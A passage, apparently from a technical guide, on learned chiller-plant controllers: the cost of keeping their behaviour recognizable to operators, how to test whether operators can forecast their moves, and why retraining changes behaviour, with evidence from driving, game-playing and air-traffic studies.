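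In the chiller plant, the prediction could be the forecast already on the screen. If it showed 24 °C for three o'clock and the controller now calculates that 23 °C would be better, a squared penalty on the one-degree gap would make it change only when the savings justify surprising the operators. The penalty's weight has to drop when the weather differs greatly from the weather forecast, or the controller will keep following a bad plan just because it was displayed. Using the operators' own expectations instead of the displayed forecast would create a similar problem. If they wrongly expected a second chiller to start, a heavy penalty would push the controller to start one.

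## Measuring what recognizability costs

A reference penalty or a legibility reward usually reduces the controller's savings. The people who approve the controller need to know by how much, and an engineer can find out by training it at several penalty weights and comparing the results.

### Drawing the trade-off curve

The engineer might choose a penalty weight of 0 and seven others between 0.1 and 10, each about twice the last. Runs with the same weight can differ by more than the penalty's effect, so each weight needs at least three training runs with different random seeds. The engineer then tests every controller on the same simulated days and plots each as one point, with its savings against its distance from the operators' practice.

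A controller can be dropped from the comparison if another saves at least as much, stays at least as close to practice, and does better on one of the two. The remaining controllers form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes the same steps for Pinterest's recommendations, which must balance two kinds of user activity. The developers evaluated 25 weights offline, removed those that another weight beat, and picked three for live tests: one near each end of the curve and a "knee" in between.

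The curve is also useful for comparing methods. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) plots reward against KL divergence for several ways of training a language model. In a plant, if a short equation saves as much as a neural network at every distance from usual practice, there is little reason to use the network.

The knee of the curve, where it bends most, is a poor guide for a plant because a smooth curve may not have one, and its apparent position depends on how the engineer scales the axes. Converting both axes to money is better. The best of two dozen controllers also probably did a little better by chance, so the engineer should measure it again on days not used to choose it.

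### The price in the invented plant

Suppose again that the cost of electricity grows with the square of the distance from 21 °C, and that a reference penalty of λ(u − 26)² pulls the condenser-water setpoint toward the operators' 26 °C. The setpoint then follows the one-step formula from the move-penalty calculation, with λ in place of w:

u = (21 + 26λ) / (1 + λ)

This is 5λ/(1 + λ) degrees above the cheapest temperature. The extra electricity is the square of that, and the full saving from going to 21 °C is 5² = 25 units. Dividing one by the other gives

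share of the saving lost = ( λ / (1 + λ) )²

(Here λ multiplies squared degrees. If the reference policy is a bell curve of width σ, this λ equals the weight on the KL divergence divided by 2σ².)

If the full saving is 600,000 a year, each unit is worth 24,000.

| λ | Setpoint | Share of saving lost | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 °C | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 22 °C | 4% | 24,000 |
| 0.67 | 23 °C | 16% | 96,000 |
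| 1 | 23.5 °C | 25% | 150,000 |
| 1.5 | 24 °C | 36% | 216,000 |
| 4 | 25 °C | 64% | 384,000 |

At λ = 1 the setpoint is halfway back to the operators' usual 26 °C, but the plant loses only a quarter of the saving. The first degree toward 26 °C reduces the saving by 24,000, and the last degree reduces it by 216,000.

If a mishandled takeover, such as a tripped chiller on a hot afternoon, costs 500,000, the more familiar setpoint must prevent 0.3 mishandled takeovers a year, or one every three years and four months, to repay the 150,000. No plant could confirm such a rate from its own records in a reasonable time, so managers have to use past incidents and simulated takeovers to judge whether it is plausible.

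Suppose those 0.3 takeovers are spread evenly over the 2.5 degrees, so each degree is worth 60,000. The plant then gains most at 22.25 °C, where it pays 37,500 for a benefit of 75,000. Any further warming costs more than it is worth, and at 23.5 °C the plant only breaks even.

A controller also saves nothing while operators have it switched off. The controller at 23.5 °C saves 450,000 if it runs all year. The one at 21 °C saves the same amount if operators switch to manual control at 26 °C for a quarter of the time.

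Making the controller move smoothly costs much less than making it behave familiarly. If all the savings come from six-hour afternoons (72 control steps) that start at 26 °C, the jump to 21 °C saves 25 units per step, or 1,800 in total. The ramp loses 16, 9, 4 and 1 units on the way down. That total of 30 is a sixtieth of the saving, or 10,000 a year. If operators mainly dislike the sudden drop, a reference penalty at λ = 1 would cost 15 times as much as a ramp and address a different complaint.

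The acceptance criterion also limits the choice of setpoint, because the plant must use at least 5% less electricity than it would at a constant 26 °C. If the full saving is 8% of the plant's electricity, this rules out any setpoint above about 24 °C.

### Where the quadratic picture fails

The formula doesn't work for on/off decisions because it assumes that the controller can move gradually from its own optimum to the operators' habit. In the earlier second-chiller example, lowering the weight on the KL divergence below about 0.81 switches the controller from leaving the chiller off to starting it and raising the chilled-water setpoint, so the controller gives up either all of the performance difference or none of it.

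No weight makes the controller choose the compromise of starting the chiller early without raising the setpoint. Going from "off" to "start early" gains 1 unit and adds ln(0.80/0.18) = 1.49 nats of distance, or 0.67 units per nat. Raising the setpoint as well gains 2 more units for 2.20 nats, or 0.91 per nat, so any weight low enough to justify the first change also justifies the second. A rule against actions that operators take less than 5% of the time would produce the compromise, so the engineer should try hard limits as well as weights.

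Equipment limits can make the formula overstate the loss from the penalty. If the chillers can't run with condenser water below 23 °C on some days, the controller without a penalty already chooses 23 °C on those days. Any λ up to 0.67 then adds no loss, and λ = 1 adds 2.25 units instead of 6.25. In the flat range that Huang and colleagues found, the setpoint could rise by 3 °C with no loss. Limits can also make the loss jump. Warmer condenser water reduces a chiller's cooling capacity, so on a very hot afternoon an extra half degree might force a second chiller to start.

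The curve can also be wrong far from current practice. In winter, cooling towers can sometimes make water cold enough to cool the buildings with the chillers off. A setpoint halfway between that temperature and 26 °C would save much less than half as much, because the chillers would still have to run. A penalty that leads to the halfway point leaves the operators with an unfamiliar plant and loses most of the savings.

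### Why the price can be zero or negative

In the simulator used for training, a perfectly trained controller without a penalty is the cheapest possible, so adding a penalty cannot save money there. This may not hold in the real plant because the simulator contains errors.

Suppose the simulator underestimates fan power, so that 17 °C looks cheapest when the true optimum is still 21 °C. Without a penalty, the controller goes to 17 °C and wastes 16 of the 25 units, leaving a real saving of 216,000. With λ = 0.8, it settles between 17 and 26 °C, at 21 °C, and saves the full 600,000, which is 384,000 more than without the penalty.

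If the simulator errs in the other direction, so that 23 °C looks cheapest, a penalty with λ = 1 raises the setpoint to 24.5 °C and cuts the real saving from 504,000 to 306,000. But errors that lead away from practice are more likely. Training in a simulator, like training on recorded data, favors actions whose value is overestimated, and years of data at 26 °C would have exposed a large error there.

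An engineer who plots the curve using only the training simulator will therefore tend to overestimate how much saving is lost by making a controller recognizable. Running the same controllers in a second simulator with different but plausible fan and chiller characteristics would show how much of the apparent saving depends on the first simulator's assumptions.

Keeping a controller's behavior recognizable reduces its performance when the gains come from running the plant in ways operators never do. Learned controllers in some real buildings have found savings outside operators' habits, and in the invented plant all of the savings are outside them. *DyDexHandover* (2025) measures a similar loss in robotics, training one robot hand to throw objects to another with a penalty for departing from a human-like policy. Training success was highest with no penalty and fell as the penalty's weight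 increased, and the researchers chose a weight of 0.2. They attribute the extra success without the penalty to unnatural behavior that overfits the training objects, so the penalty might reduce success less on new objects.

Changing operators' practice can be better than accepting the loss from keeping the controller close to it. If the operators of the invented plant get used to 24 °C and the engineer refits the reference policy, λ = 1 gives 22.5 °C and the loss falls from 150,000 to 54,000.

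### Driving with a human reference

Researchers who train simulated drivers have measured the trade-off between recognizable behavior and performance in detail. They often use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. The copies can learn behavior that works with each other but not with people, so some researchers train a separate policy to imitate human drivers and penalize the self-play policy for departing from it.

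Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, did this with 30 minutes of recorded driving and a range of penalty weights. At a weight of 0.06, the cars stayed about 60% closer to the recorded human paths than without a penalty, and the share reaching their destination fell by about 1%. They then tested the policy in new scenes, where it drove one car while the others replayed recorded human trips. With the penalty, the collision rate fell from 27.3% to 14.7%, and the share of cars reaching their destination rose from 67% to 76%.

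However, they went off the road more often, 9.3% of the time compared with 7.0%, and the rate rose as the weight increased. The clone had learned from flawed data, because replaying the recorded actions in the simulator sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time. A plant's reference policy can pass on flaws in the same way, and the measured performance loss from staying recognizable then includes their effect.

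In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with far more simulated driving, about 63 years. They kept the penalty weight fixed and varied the amount of human data used to train the clone. The table shows results for 10,000 new scenes with recorded human traffic. The score is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

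| Human driving data | Score | Collisions the car caused | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no penalty | 0.967 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 0.941 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.973 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty did not lower this score, and it reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds. With only 10 minutes, the score fell by 2.6 points, probably because the clone was poor. Driving by itself, the 10-minute clone scored 0.24 and the 30-minute clone 0.37. The 30-minute clone worked well as a reference even though it failed in most scenes as a driver. An engineer with little historian data will probably still need a lower penalty weight.

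The score also leaves out time. The cars with the penalty took 64 steps on average to finish, or 6.4 seconds, compared with 38 steps without it. Cornelisse and colleagues see this as an improvement, since people don't try to arrive as fast as possible. But a controller that took 68% longer to do its job would look worse if performance were measured by time, and a plant pays for electricity by the hour. Whether recognizability seems to reduce performance depends heavily on what the performance measure includes.

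*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small clone with a large traffic model that sees the whole scene, and used it to train a policy about a fiftieth of its size. On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings, the policy scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for self-play without a reference and 0.716 for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method. Most of the gain came from the KL penalty. A bonus for actions with high probability under the traffic model added little, and without the penalty it slightly lowered realism.

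The quality of the reference mattered less here than in the 10-minute experiment. A much smaller traffic model, with a realism of 0.64, still produced a policy that scored 0.73. With the KL penalty in place, Chang and colleagues could also remove the reward for reaching a destination without reducing realism.

### Board and card games

Games give the clearest trade-off curves because every move is recorded. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied four games in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. One was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give one another a limited number of hints. The team trained a clone of human players on about 236,000 online games, then added a search program that estimates the value of each move by playing out the rest of the game. The program chooses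 the most probable move under the formula from the chiller example, with the clone as the reference policy. The table shows how often the program's choice matched the human player's, and the average score when one or both players used the search.

| λ | Matches human move | Score, one player searching | Score, both searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
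| 1 | 60.2% | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

λ = 0.5 is a better choice than λ = 0 here because it scores higher and is more than twice as likely to match a human move. Above 0.5, programs that match people more often score slightly lower.

The poor result at λ = 0 has a cause similar to the error in the plant simulator. The search assumes that the partner plays like the clone, and it predicts the hidden cards with a network trained on the clone's games. Without a penalty, the search leads to positions where the network's predictions are probably poor. When both players search, neither plays like the clone, so each search also has the wrong model of its partner.

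Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and betray alliances. Jacob and colleagues used the version without talking, where players can signal their intentions only through moves. Against six copies of the clone, a player of equal strength would earn 14.3% of the points. Their program earned 46.5% with no penalty, 52.7% at a penalty weight of 0.001, 44.2% at 0.01 and 21.1% at 0.1. LION's return curve rises and falls in the same way. At 0.1 the program predicted human moves as well as the clone did, but earned less than half as many points as it did with no penalty.

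In chess and Go, search with a suitable penalty predicted human moves slightly better than the clone did. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The program also won more than 85% of its games against the clone. These results only show an improvement over imitation. Programs trained without human games play far better than any person, in ways that people find hard to understand, so keeping play recognizable must sacrifice a lot of strength compared with the best possible play.

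### Playing with people

The most relevant tests used human players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 participants, in which one program played six people in each game. Two programs trained with a human reference ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, earning 27% and 26% of the points. A program trained by self-play without human data ranked 32nd and earned 13%.

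The first- and third-ranked programs were trained with different penalties, and the one with the stronger minimum penalty did just as well. The margins of error were about 4 points, so a small loss in performance could have gone undetected. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose one of these two as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

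Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested Hanabi programs with people who hadn't played with them before. A program trained without a penalty had scored 23.19 with the human clone as its partner, but it averaged 16.73 with 56 real players. People are less consistent than a clone, and some of the players were beginners, but Hu and colleagues suspect that the program had also overfitted to the clone's flaws. Their own program, which used a penalty, averaged 17.18, too small a difference to show which program was better. In a longer series with experts, their program scored 22.23 and the one without a penalty scored 21.21, but chance could explain that difference too.

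The 14 experts among the 56 players scored 23.1 with other experts but only 19.3 with the penalized program. Experts share conventions, and most of them play on websites other than the one that supplied the training data. A plant that fits its reference policy to records from another plant, or from operators who have since retired, could have the same problem.

### How far human-likeness stands for recognition

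Matching human moves measures familiarity, but familiar behavior can still be hard to predict. Even the Hanabi clone matched only 63.6% of human moves, largely because people play differently, so a partner might be wrong about its next move a third of the time.

The driving studies have a further weakness, because recorded drivers don't react and can't be surprised. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say that only real-world driving can truly test whether a policy is compatible with people. Realism scores can also penalize harmless differences. Chang and colleagues describe a recorded car that turned into a parking lot, while their simulated car received a low score for driving straight on, legally and safely. Studies of games have similar limits. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) evaluates Hanabi programs with artificial partners trained on human games, and acknowledges that the final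 check on those partners requires play with people.

The games also differ from a plant in what the reward measures. In Hanabi, a hint that the partner misreads lowers the score directly, so being understood is part of performance, but an energy reward doesn't measure whether operators understand the controller. The finding that a mild penalty's benefits offset its harm to performance therefore applies to a plant only where the penalty corrects simulator errors or keeps operators from switching the controller off.

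No one in these studies had to supervise a program, spot a fault in it or take over from it. Distance from practice is still useful for narrowing two dozen trained controllers to three or four, since software can calculate it overnight. The engineer can then ask operators to predict what those few will do, and redraw the curve using the operators' prediction errors instead of distance.

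## Testing whether operators can anticipate the next move

The engineer tests each of the three or four controllers still under consideration for the invented chiller plant by pausing a simulation, asking an operator to predict the controller's next move, letting the controller act, and comparing its move with the prediction.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a test of this kind with 124 non-experts in AI. A learned agent played a simple strategy game where it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. The participants saw the frozen game, predicted what the agent would attack and gave a reason before seeing what it did.

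### Setting up the questions

The historian supplies the weather, load and starting temperatures of real days. It can't supply the rest of the situation, because its records show the plant under the old control. The engineer therefore starts the simulator from a recorded morning, lets the learned controller run for a few hours, and stops at a chosen moment. The operator sees the usual control-room display, can scroll back through the trends, and answers:

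> It is 14:00. What will the condenser-water setpoint be at 15:00? Will a second chiller start before then? What makes you think so? How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?

The one-hour horizon matches the acceptance criterion, which counts a forecast as correct if it is within 1 °C. Asking about the next five-minute step would be easier to set up but less useful. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) warn in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that people can sometimes guess the next action easily, but that doing so explains little about long-term behavior.

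After each answer, the simulation runs on for the hour so that the operator sees the outcome. This may make later questions easier, so each operator should get the questions in a different order. The stops shouldn't all come just before a move, or operators will learn that a stop means a move is coming. If the control room displays the controller's own forecast, the engineer should hide it for half the questions, since operators could otherwise copy it.

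About a quarter of the questions should involve upsets, such as a chiller trip, a sudden drop in load or a stuck sensor. The engineer can also mix in normal situations that look odd and ask operators whether something is wrong. Suppose operators report a fault in 80% of real faults and 20% of these normal situations. If one surprise in 30 is a real fault, about one in eight of their reports will be right.

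### Choosing and preparing the operators

The test participants should be the operators who will supervise the controller, drawn from every shift and not including anyone who helped tune it. Published studies mostly test other people. In *Let people fail!* (2024), for instance, participants worked with a simplified nuclear plant whose rules they did not know, and could ask an artificial agent what it would do at each step and why. Novices suited that study because it was about learning, but they lack the habits that can help or mislead an operator.

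Language models can't replace operators in these tests either. Researchers increasingly use them in place of people to test whether explanations make a system's outputs predictable, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that they can make their predictions without relying on the explanations. If a model predicted the controller's moves correctly from its own knowledge of chillers, the plant would learn little about whether its night shift could predict them.

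Operators need some practice before the first test, and watching the controller run is probably better preparation than reading about it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to pursue four different goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who saw a video of the agent in a similar situation were right 53.0% of the time. Accuracy was 34.9% with a forecast of the agent's rewards, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with an image highlighting what had influenced the agent.

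A short session may not teach operators much. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that predictions improved over the 14 decision points, although participants saw the agent's choice every time. Experts may learn with more study. In an example from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a chess grandmaster found the learned program AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before studying its play and in two of four afterward. This is very little evidence, since it comes from one player and a few puzzles.

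The plant should therefore test operators once after a day of practice and again after about six weeks of use. The first result shows whether they are ready to supervise the controller, and the second shows whether they can learn its behavior. If they do poorly at first and well later, the plant may only need a longer period in which operators review the controller's proposals, as operators did at the Japanese refiner ENEOS. The second test needs new situations. Half the operators can start with question set A and the other half with set B, then switch for the second test, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for learning.

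### Scoring when the setpoint seldom moves

Rare setpoint changes distort operators' scores in the same way as the scores of a model fitted to the historian. If the setpoint stays the same in 85% of the situations, an operator who always answers "no change" scores 85%. The table compares this operator with two others.

| Operator | Correct when the setpoint holds | Correct when it changes | Overall score | Average of the first two columns |
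|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no change" | 100% | 0% | 85% | 50% |
| Foresees half the changes | 90% | 50% | 84% | 70% |
| Foresees most changes | 95% | 80% | 93% | 88% |

The second operator has a lower overall score than the first but knows far more about the controller. The engineer should therefore report scores for the two kinds of situation separately and choose about half the questions from moments before a change.

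To estimate how often operators would be surprised on a normal day, the engineer then has to weight the results by how often holds and changes normally occur. If operators are right in 92% of the holds and 69% of the changes, and holds make up 85% of normal operation, their everyday accuracy is 0.85 × 92% + 0.15 × 69%, or about 89%. They would miss about one forecast in nine, while the acceptance criterion allows one in 24.

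If the setpoint changed only once in 30 hours, an operator who always answered "no change" would meet the criterion. A plant with such a steady controller needs a second threshold for the changes alone, such as foreseeing four out of five.

It also helps to ask operators what they would do themselves. If they forecast the controller's moves correctly only when they would make the same moves, they are relying on their own practice. Correct forecasts of moves they wouldn't make show that they have learned how the controller behaves.

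### How many operators

Say 12 operators answer 25 questions each and get 60% right. If all 300 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or 2.8 percentage points. But answers from one person resemble each other, because some operators understand the controller better than others. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of

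1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

and the standard error rises to 5.2 points. The 300 answers are worth about 88 independent ones, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

| Operators | Questions each | Standard error if independent | Standard error with correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 2.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 12 | 50 | 2.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 24 | 25 | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

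Doubling the number of questions barely helps, while doubling the number of operators helps a lot. A plant with only 12 operators can't double them, but it can test the same people both times. Their differences in skill then mostly cancel, and the standard error of the change between the two tests is about 3.8 points. With 12 different operators the second time, it would be 7.4. (Both figures assume that the two question sets are equally hard.)

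Correlation among forecasts from the same operator also weakens the evidence for the acceptance criterion, which called for about 70 independent forecasts without a miss. Six forecasts from each of 12 operators make 72, but they count as only about 48 independent ones. By the same rough calculation, the plant would need about 13 forecasts from each operator, or 156 in total.

Very small studies can look more decisive than they are. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps ahead in a game played by learned agents. With diagrams of cause and effect, the players got all eight answers right. With a more common kind of explanation and the chance to look back at earlier moments, they got four of eight. If the choice of aid made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the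 time, and the researchers present the result only as exploratory.

How well people predict an agent's next move depends on the situation as well as the person. In Anderson and colleagues' game, at least 75% of participants without explanations were right at four of the decision points, but at others every group did worse than guessing. At one decision point, 77% were wrong, and many of them expected the agent to attack a weak enemy tank that threatened its allies. Anderson and colleagues warn that pooling results from such different situations cancels out the effects.

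An average of 60% could therefore mean that operators are somewhat unsure everywhere, or that they are nearly always right on ordinary days and nearly always wrong when the load drops suddenly. The second case is more dangerous but easier to fix. The engineer should look first for situations where most operators gave the same wrong answer. Scores for upsets alone will be imprecise, since six upset questions for each of 12 operators give a standard error of about 7 points at 60% correct.

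### Right forecasts for the wrong reasons

An operator may correctly predict that the setpoint will fall, but for the wrong reason. For example, the operator may expect the drop because evening is coming, when the controller is responding to a fall in load. The prediction will then be wrong on the first evening when the load stays high. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore scores predictions of the agent's action and its intent separately. In one of its examples, an engineer in a simulated rescue moves south toward a room full of rubble. Someone who predicts the move but thinks the engineer is going to explore another room gets credit for the action but not the intent.

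The engineer can test the operator's stated reason in the simulator, since a plant controller has no stored intent to compare with the operator's answer. If the operator says the setpoint will fall because evening is coming, the engineer reruns the hour with the load held constant. If the setpoint no longer falls, the operator had the wrong reason.

The written reasons are also useful for finding out why forecasts fail. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested 25 algorithms that rank social media posts, with 1,250 participants. Each person saw a feed that one algorithm had ranked, with no description of how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm met three conditions:

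- They already knew the concept behind it.
- The concept formed a single idea.
- They applied the concept the same way the algorithm did.

When an algorithm failed any of the three conditions, prediction accuracy was close to chance, even for some algorithms that only counted words. Some algorithms built on language models were easy to predict because they met all three.

The conditions carry over well to a chiller plant. Operators know what wet-bulb temperature is, so a setpoint that stays 3 °C above it should be easy to forecast. A setpoint that depends on a bearing temperature fails the first condition, and one that depends on six unrelated readings fails the second. A failure of the third is easier to miss. For example, a controller might run the towers harder when the load has risen over the last five minutes, while operators judge a rise over the last hour. Operators would then forecast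 wrongly even though their reasons sounded right.

Operators' confidence needs checking too, because Towers and colleagues found that people were often overconfident. When people saw a description of the agent's next action, the more confident ones were less accurate. Participants' ratings of how well they understood each kind of explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. So asking operators whether they understand the controller, like asking whether it feels predictable, can't replace having them forecast its next move.

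### Why acceptance is a poor substitute

Recording whether operators accept a controller's moves is easier than collecting their forecasts of those moves. The best evidence on acceptance comes from air traffic control, where researchers have studied strategic conformance, meaning how closely an automated system's way of solving problems appears to match a person's own. This is similar to familiarity in a plant controller, but it is measured separately for each person.

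*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports an experiment in which 16 air traffic controllers in Ireland first directed simulated traffic by hand. Each two-minute scenario contained two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Each controller faced the same conflict four times without knowing it, because the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points.

About two weeks later, the same people worked with what they thought was an automated adviser but was actually a replay of recorded solutions. Half the time it proposed the person's own earlier solution to that conflict, and half the time a colleague's different but workable one. The person had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice.

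The participants accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and responded faster to their own (4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9). But they rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, and said they hadn't recognized the replays. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, lists 61 rejections (23.8%), but 64 fits the other totals in the thesis.

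One possible explanation was a bias against computers. In a follow-up, five experienced air traffic controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a person or a computer. They said they preferred the human adviser, but their decisions in the simulation didn't reflect that preference. Another explanation was that people don't solve the same conflict the same way every time. Westin analyzed the solutions controllers had made by hand and found that they were consistent about the broad plan, such as which aircraft should pass behind the other, but inconsistent about details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees.

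Plant operators may be inconsistent in the same way, which limits how well they can forecast. The engineer can measure this inconsistency by repeating a few situations with the dates changed. If an operator gives the same answer to a repeated yes-or-no question only 80% of the time, their forecasts can be right at most about 89% of the time, even for a controller that always acts the same way in that situation. Operators may do better on broad questions, such as whether a second chiller will start, than on exact setpoints.

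The experiment also shows that acceptance can be a misleading measure of anticipation. Air traffic controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that, under time pressure, they didn't fully evaluate it. Acceptance may therefore have been highest when they were checking least. A busy plant operator could approve every move without forecasting any of them, while another could correctly foresee a drop to 21 °C and switch the controller off beforehand.

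Later experiments found a weaker effect of conformance. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), nine trainees accepted their own solutions more often than other people's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and nine people are too few to detect a modest effect. Westin points out that the researchers recorded the trainees' solutions on one kind of display, and that the trainees solved conflicts differently on the other. A plant that redesigns its screens when it installs a learned controller may change operators' habits in the same way, so the reference policy would describe how they used to work.

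In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues used models instead of replays. They recruited 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyzed data from 32 of them. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. The first imitated the individual controller, the second imitated the group, and the third came from a reinforcement learning system that ignored controllers' preferences and aimed for short, safe routes.

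There was too little data to train a reliable network for each person, so the researchers built the personal models by looking for consistent patterns in the six solutions. Most people had varied even in which aircraft they moved. The results were mixed:

| Test | Advice that people agreed with more | Advice that they agreed with less |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first scenario | Optimized | Personal and group |
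| Sweden, first scenario | Personal and optimized | Group |
| Sweden, second scenario | Personal and group | Optimized |

In the first Italian scenario, people even rated the optimized advice as more like their own solutions than the advice meant to imitate those solutions. Most of the disagreement seemed to be about the distance that the advice would leave between the two aircraft. People generally responded better to the optimized advice when this distance was close to the one they usually kept. More information about the reasoning behind the advice didn't raise acceptance overall, and it seemed to lower acceptance among people who preferred a different distance, perhaps because they could see the mismatch more clearly.

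In the chiller plant, the equivalent might be how close the controller runs to the chillers' minimum lift. Operators who are used to a wide margin may be uncomfortable with every move of a controller that keeps a narrow one. The engineer could ask them what margin they expect the controller to keep, and the answer might explain many wrong forecasts. None of the air traffic experiments measured forecasts, because participants judged each piece of advice only after seeing it.

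### Evidence from control rooms

Control room researchers already treat anticipation as part of the operator's job. Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen, in *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, include estimating the automation's future states in what they call automation awareness. A report for the US Department of Energy, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), states that operators must be able to understand and predict automation in nuclear plants.

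Most control-room experiments haven't measured whether operators can anticipate the automation's next move. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three studies that tested displays of what the automation was doing, with licensed crews in full nuclear simulators. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people handle upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some of them with recommendations from a system that used reinforcement learning. The researchers reported lower perceived workload and better situational awareness with the recommendations, but didn't test whether people could predict what the system would recommend.

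There seems to be no published experiment in which process operators forecast the moves of a learned controller. The closest studies used students, online volunteers and players of strategy games. A plant could collect such forecasts with little effort by adding a line to the hourly log where the operator writes the setpoint they expect an hour later. That would give 24 forecasts a day, or 720 in a 30-day month, made during real shifts with their interruptions. The log will contain few upsets, so the simulator test would still be needed for those.

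## Keeping behavior consistent when the controller is retrained

Suppose the hourly log shows that operators of the example plant can accurately forecast what their controller will do. The engineer then retrains it on the past summer's data. The new version saves as much electricity as the old one, but it lets the condenser water warm up on cool evenings, which the old one never did. The monthly energy report looks the same, but the operators' evening forecasts are now wrong.

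### Why an equally good version can act differently

Retraining a controller from new random weights can produce a different policy that scores equally well on the training objective. Small changes to the objective can also produce a different policy, as happened when Swazinna and colleagues trained policies separately with slightly different penalty weights.

Near-ties between actions add to the problem, because a controller takes the action with the highest estimated value even if its lead is tiny. If the old version estimated the value of starting the second chiller early at 1.00 and of leaving it off at 0.99, an error of 0.02 in the new version's estimates can reverse the choice. The electricity bill hardly changes, but the operator sees the chiller stay off in conditions where it would have started early last month.

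New data can change a controller's behavior before any retraining. Engineers usually scale each reading by its average and spread before the network receives it. If outdoor temperatures in the old data averaged 25 °C with a spread of 5 °C, a reading of 30 °C went in as 1.0. If a hotter summer raises the average to 27 °C and the spread stays the same, that reading goes in as 0.6. An engineer who recalculates the scaling but keeps the old weights will therefore have a controller that treats 30 °C as it used to treat 28 °C.

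Replacing a sensor has a similar effect. Say a new wet-bulb sensor reads 0.8 °C higher than the old one in the same weather. The unchanged policy will act as if the day were more humid. Retraining can restore the policy's earlier behavior in the same weather, but the policy will then respond differently to the same reading.

### How much a policy changes during training

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much a single training update changes the behavior of agents that learn Atari video games. These agents estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. After one update, the preferred action changed in about 10% of all states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

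Much of this change has no benefit. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Stopping the same training run one update later could therefore produce a noticeably different controller with the same score. At that rate, the invented plant's controller would make a different choice about the second chiller in about 14 of its 288 daily decisions. Games are a poor guide to the exact rate in a plant, but on/off commands can flip as game actions do, whereas a setpoint may shift only slightly.

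The cause lies largely in how neural networks store what they learn. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, write the change in the policy's output for a state s̄, after an update on another state s, as approximately

[ ∇π(s̄) · ∇π(s) ] × (the push that training applies at s)

Here ∇π(s) lists how sensitive the output in state s is to each weight, so the bracket is large when the outputs in both states depend on the same weights. An update that fits a July afternoon can therefore move the setpoint for a November morning. Tang and Berseth also describe a feedback loop in which unintended policy changes distort the value estimates, which then bias the next policy change.

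Schaul and colleagues found that churn stayed high when they kept the training data fixed, and dropped sharply only when the agent had just a linear function to learn. This is another reason to consider a short equation or a few tuned gains for a controller that is likely to be retrained often.

### What an update does to the people who work with it

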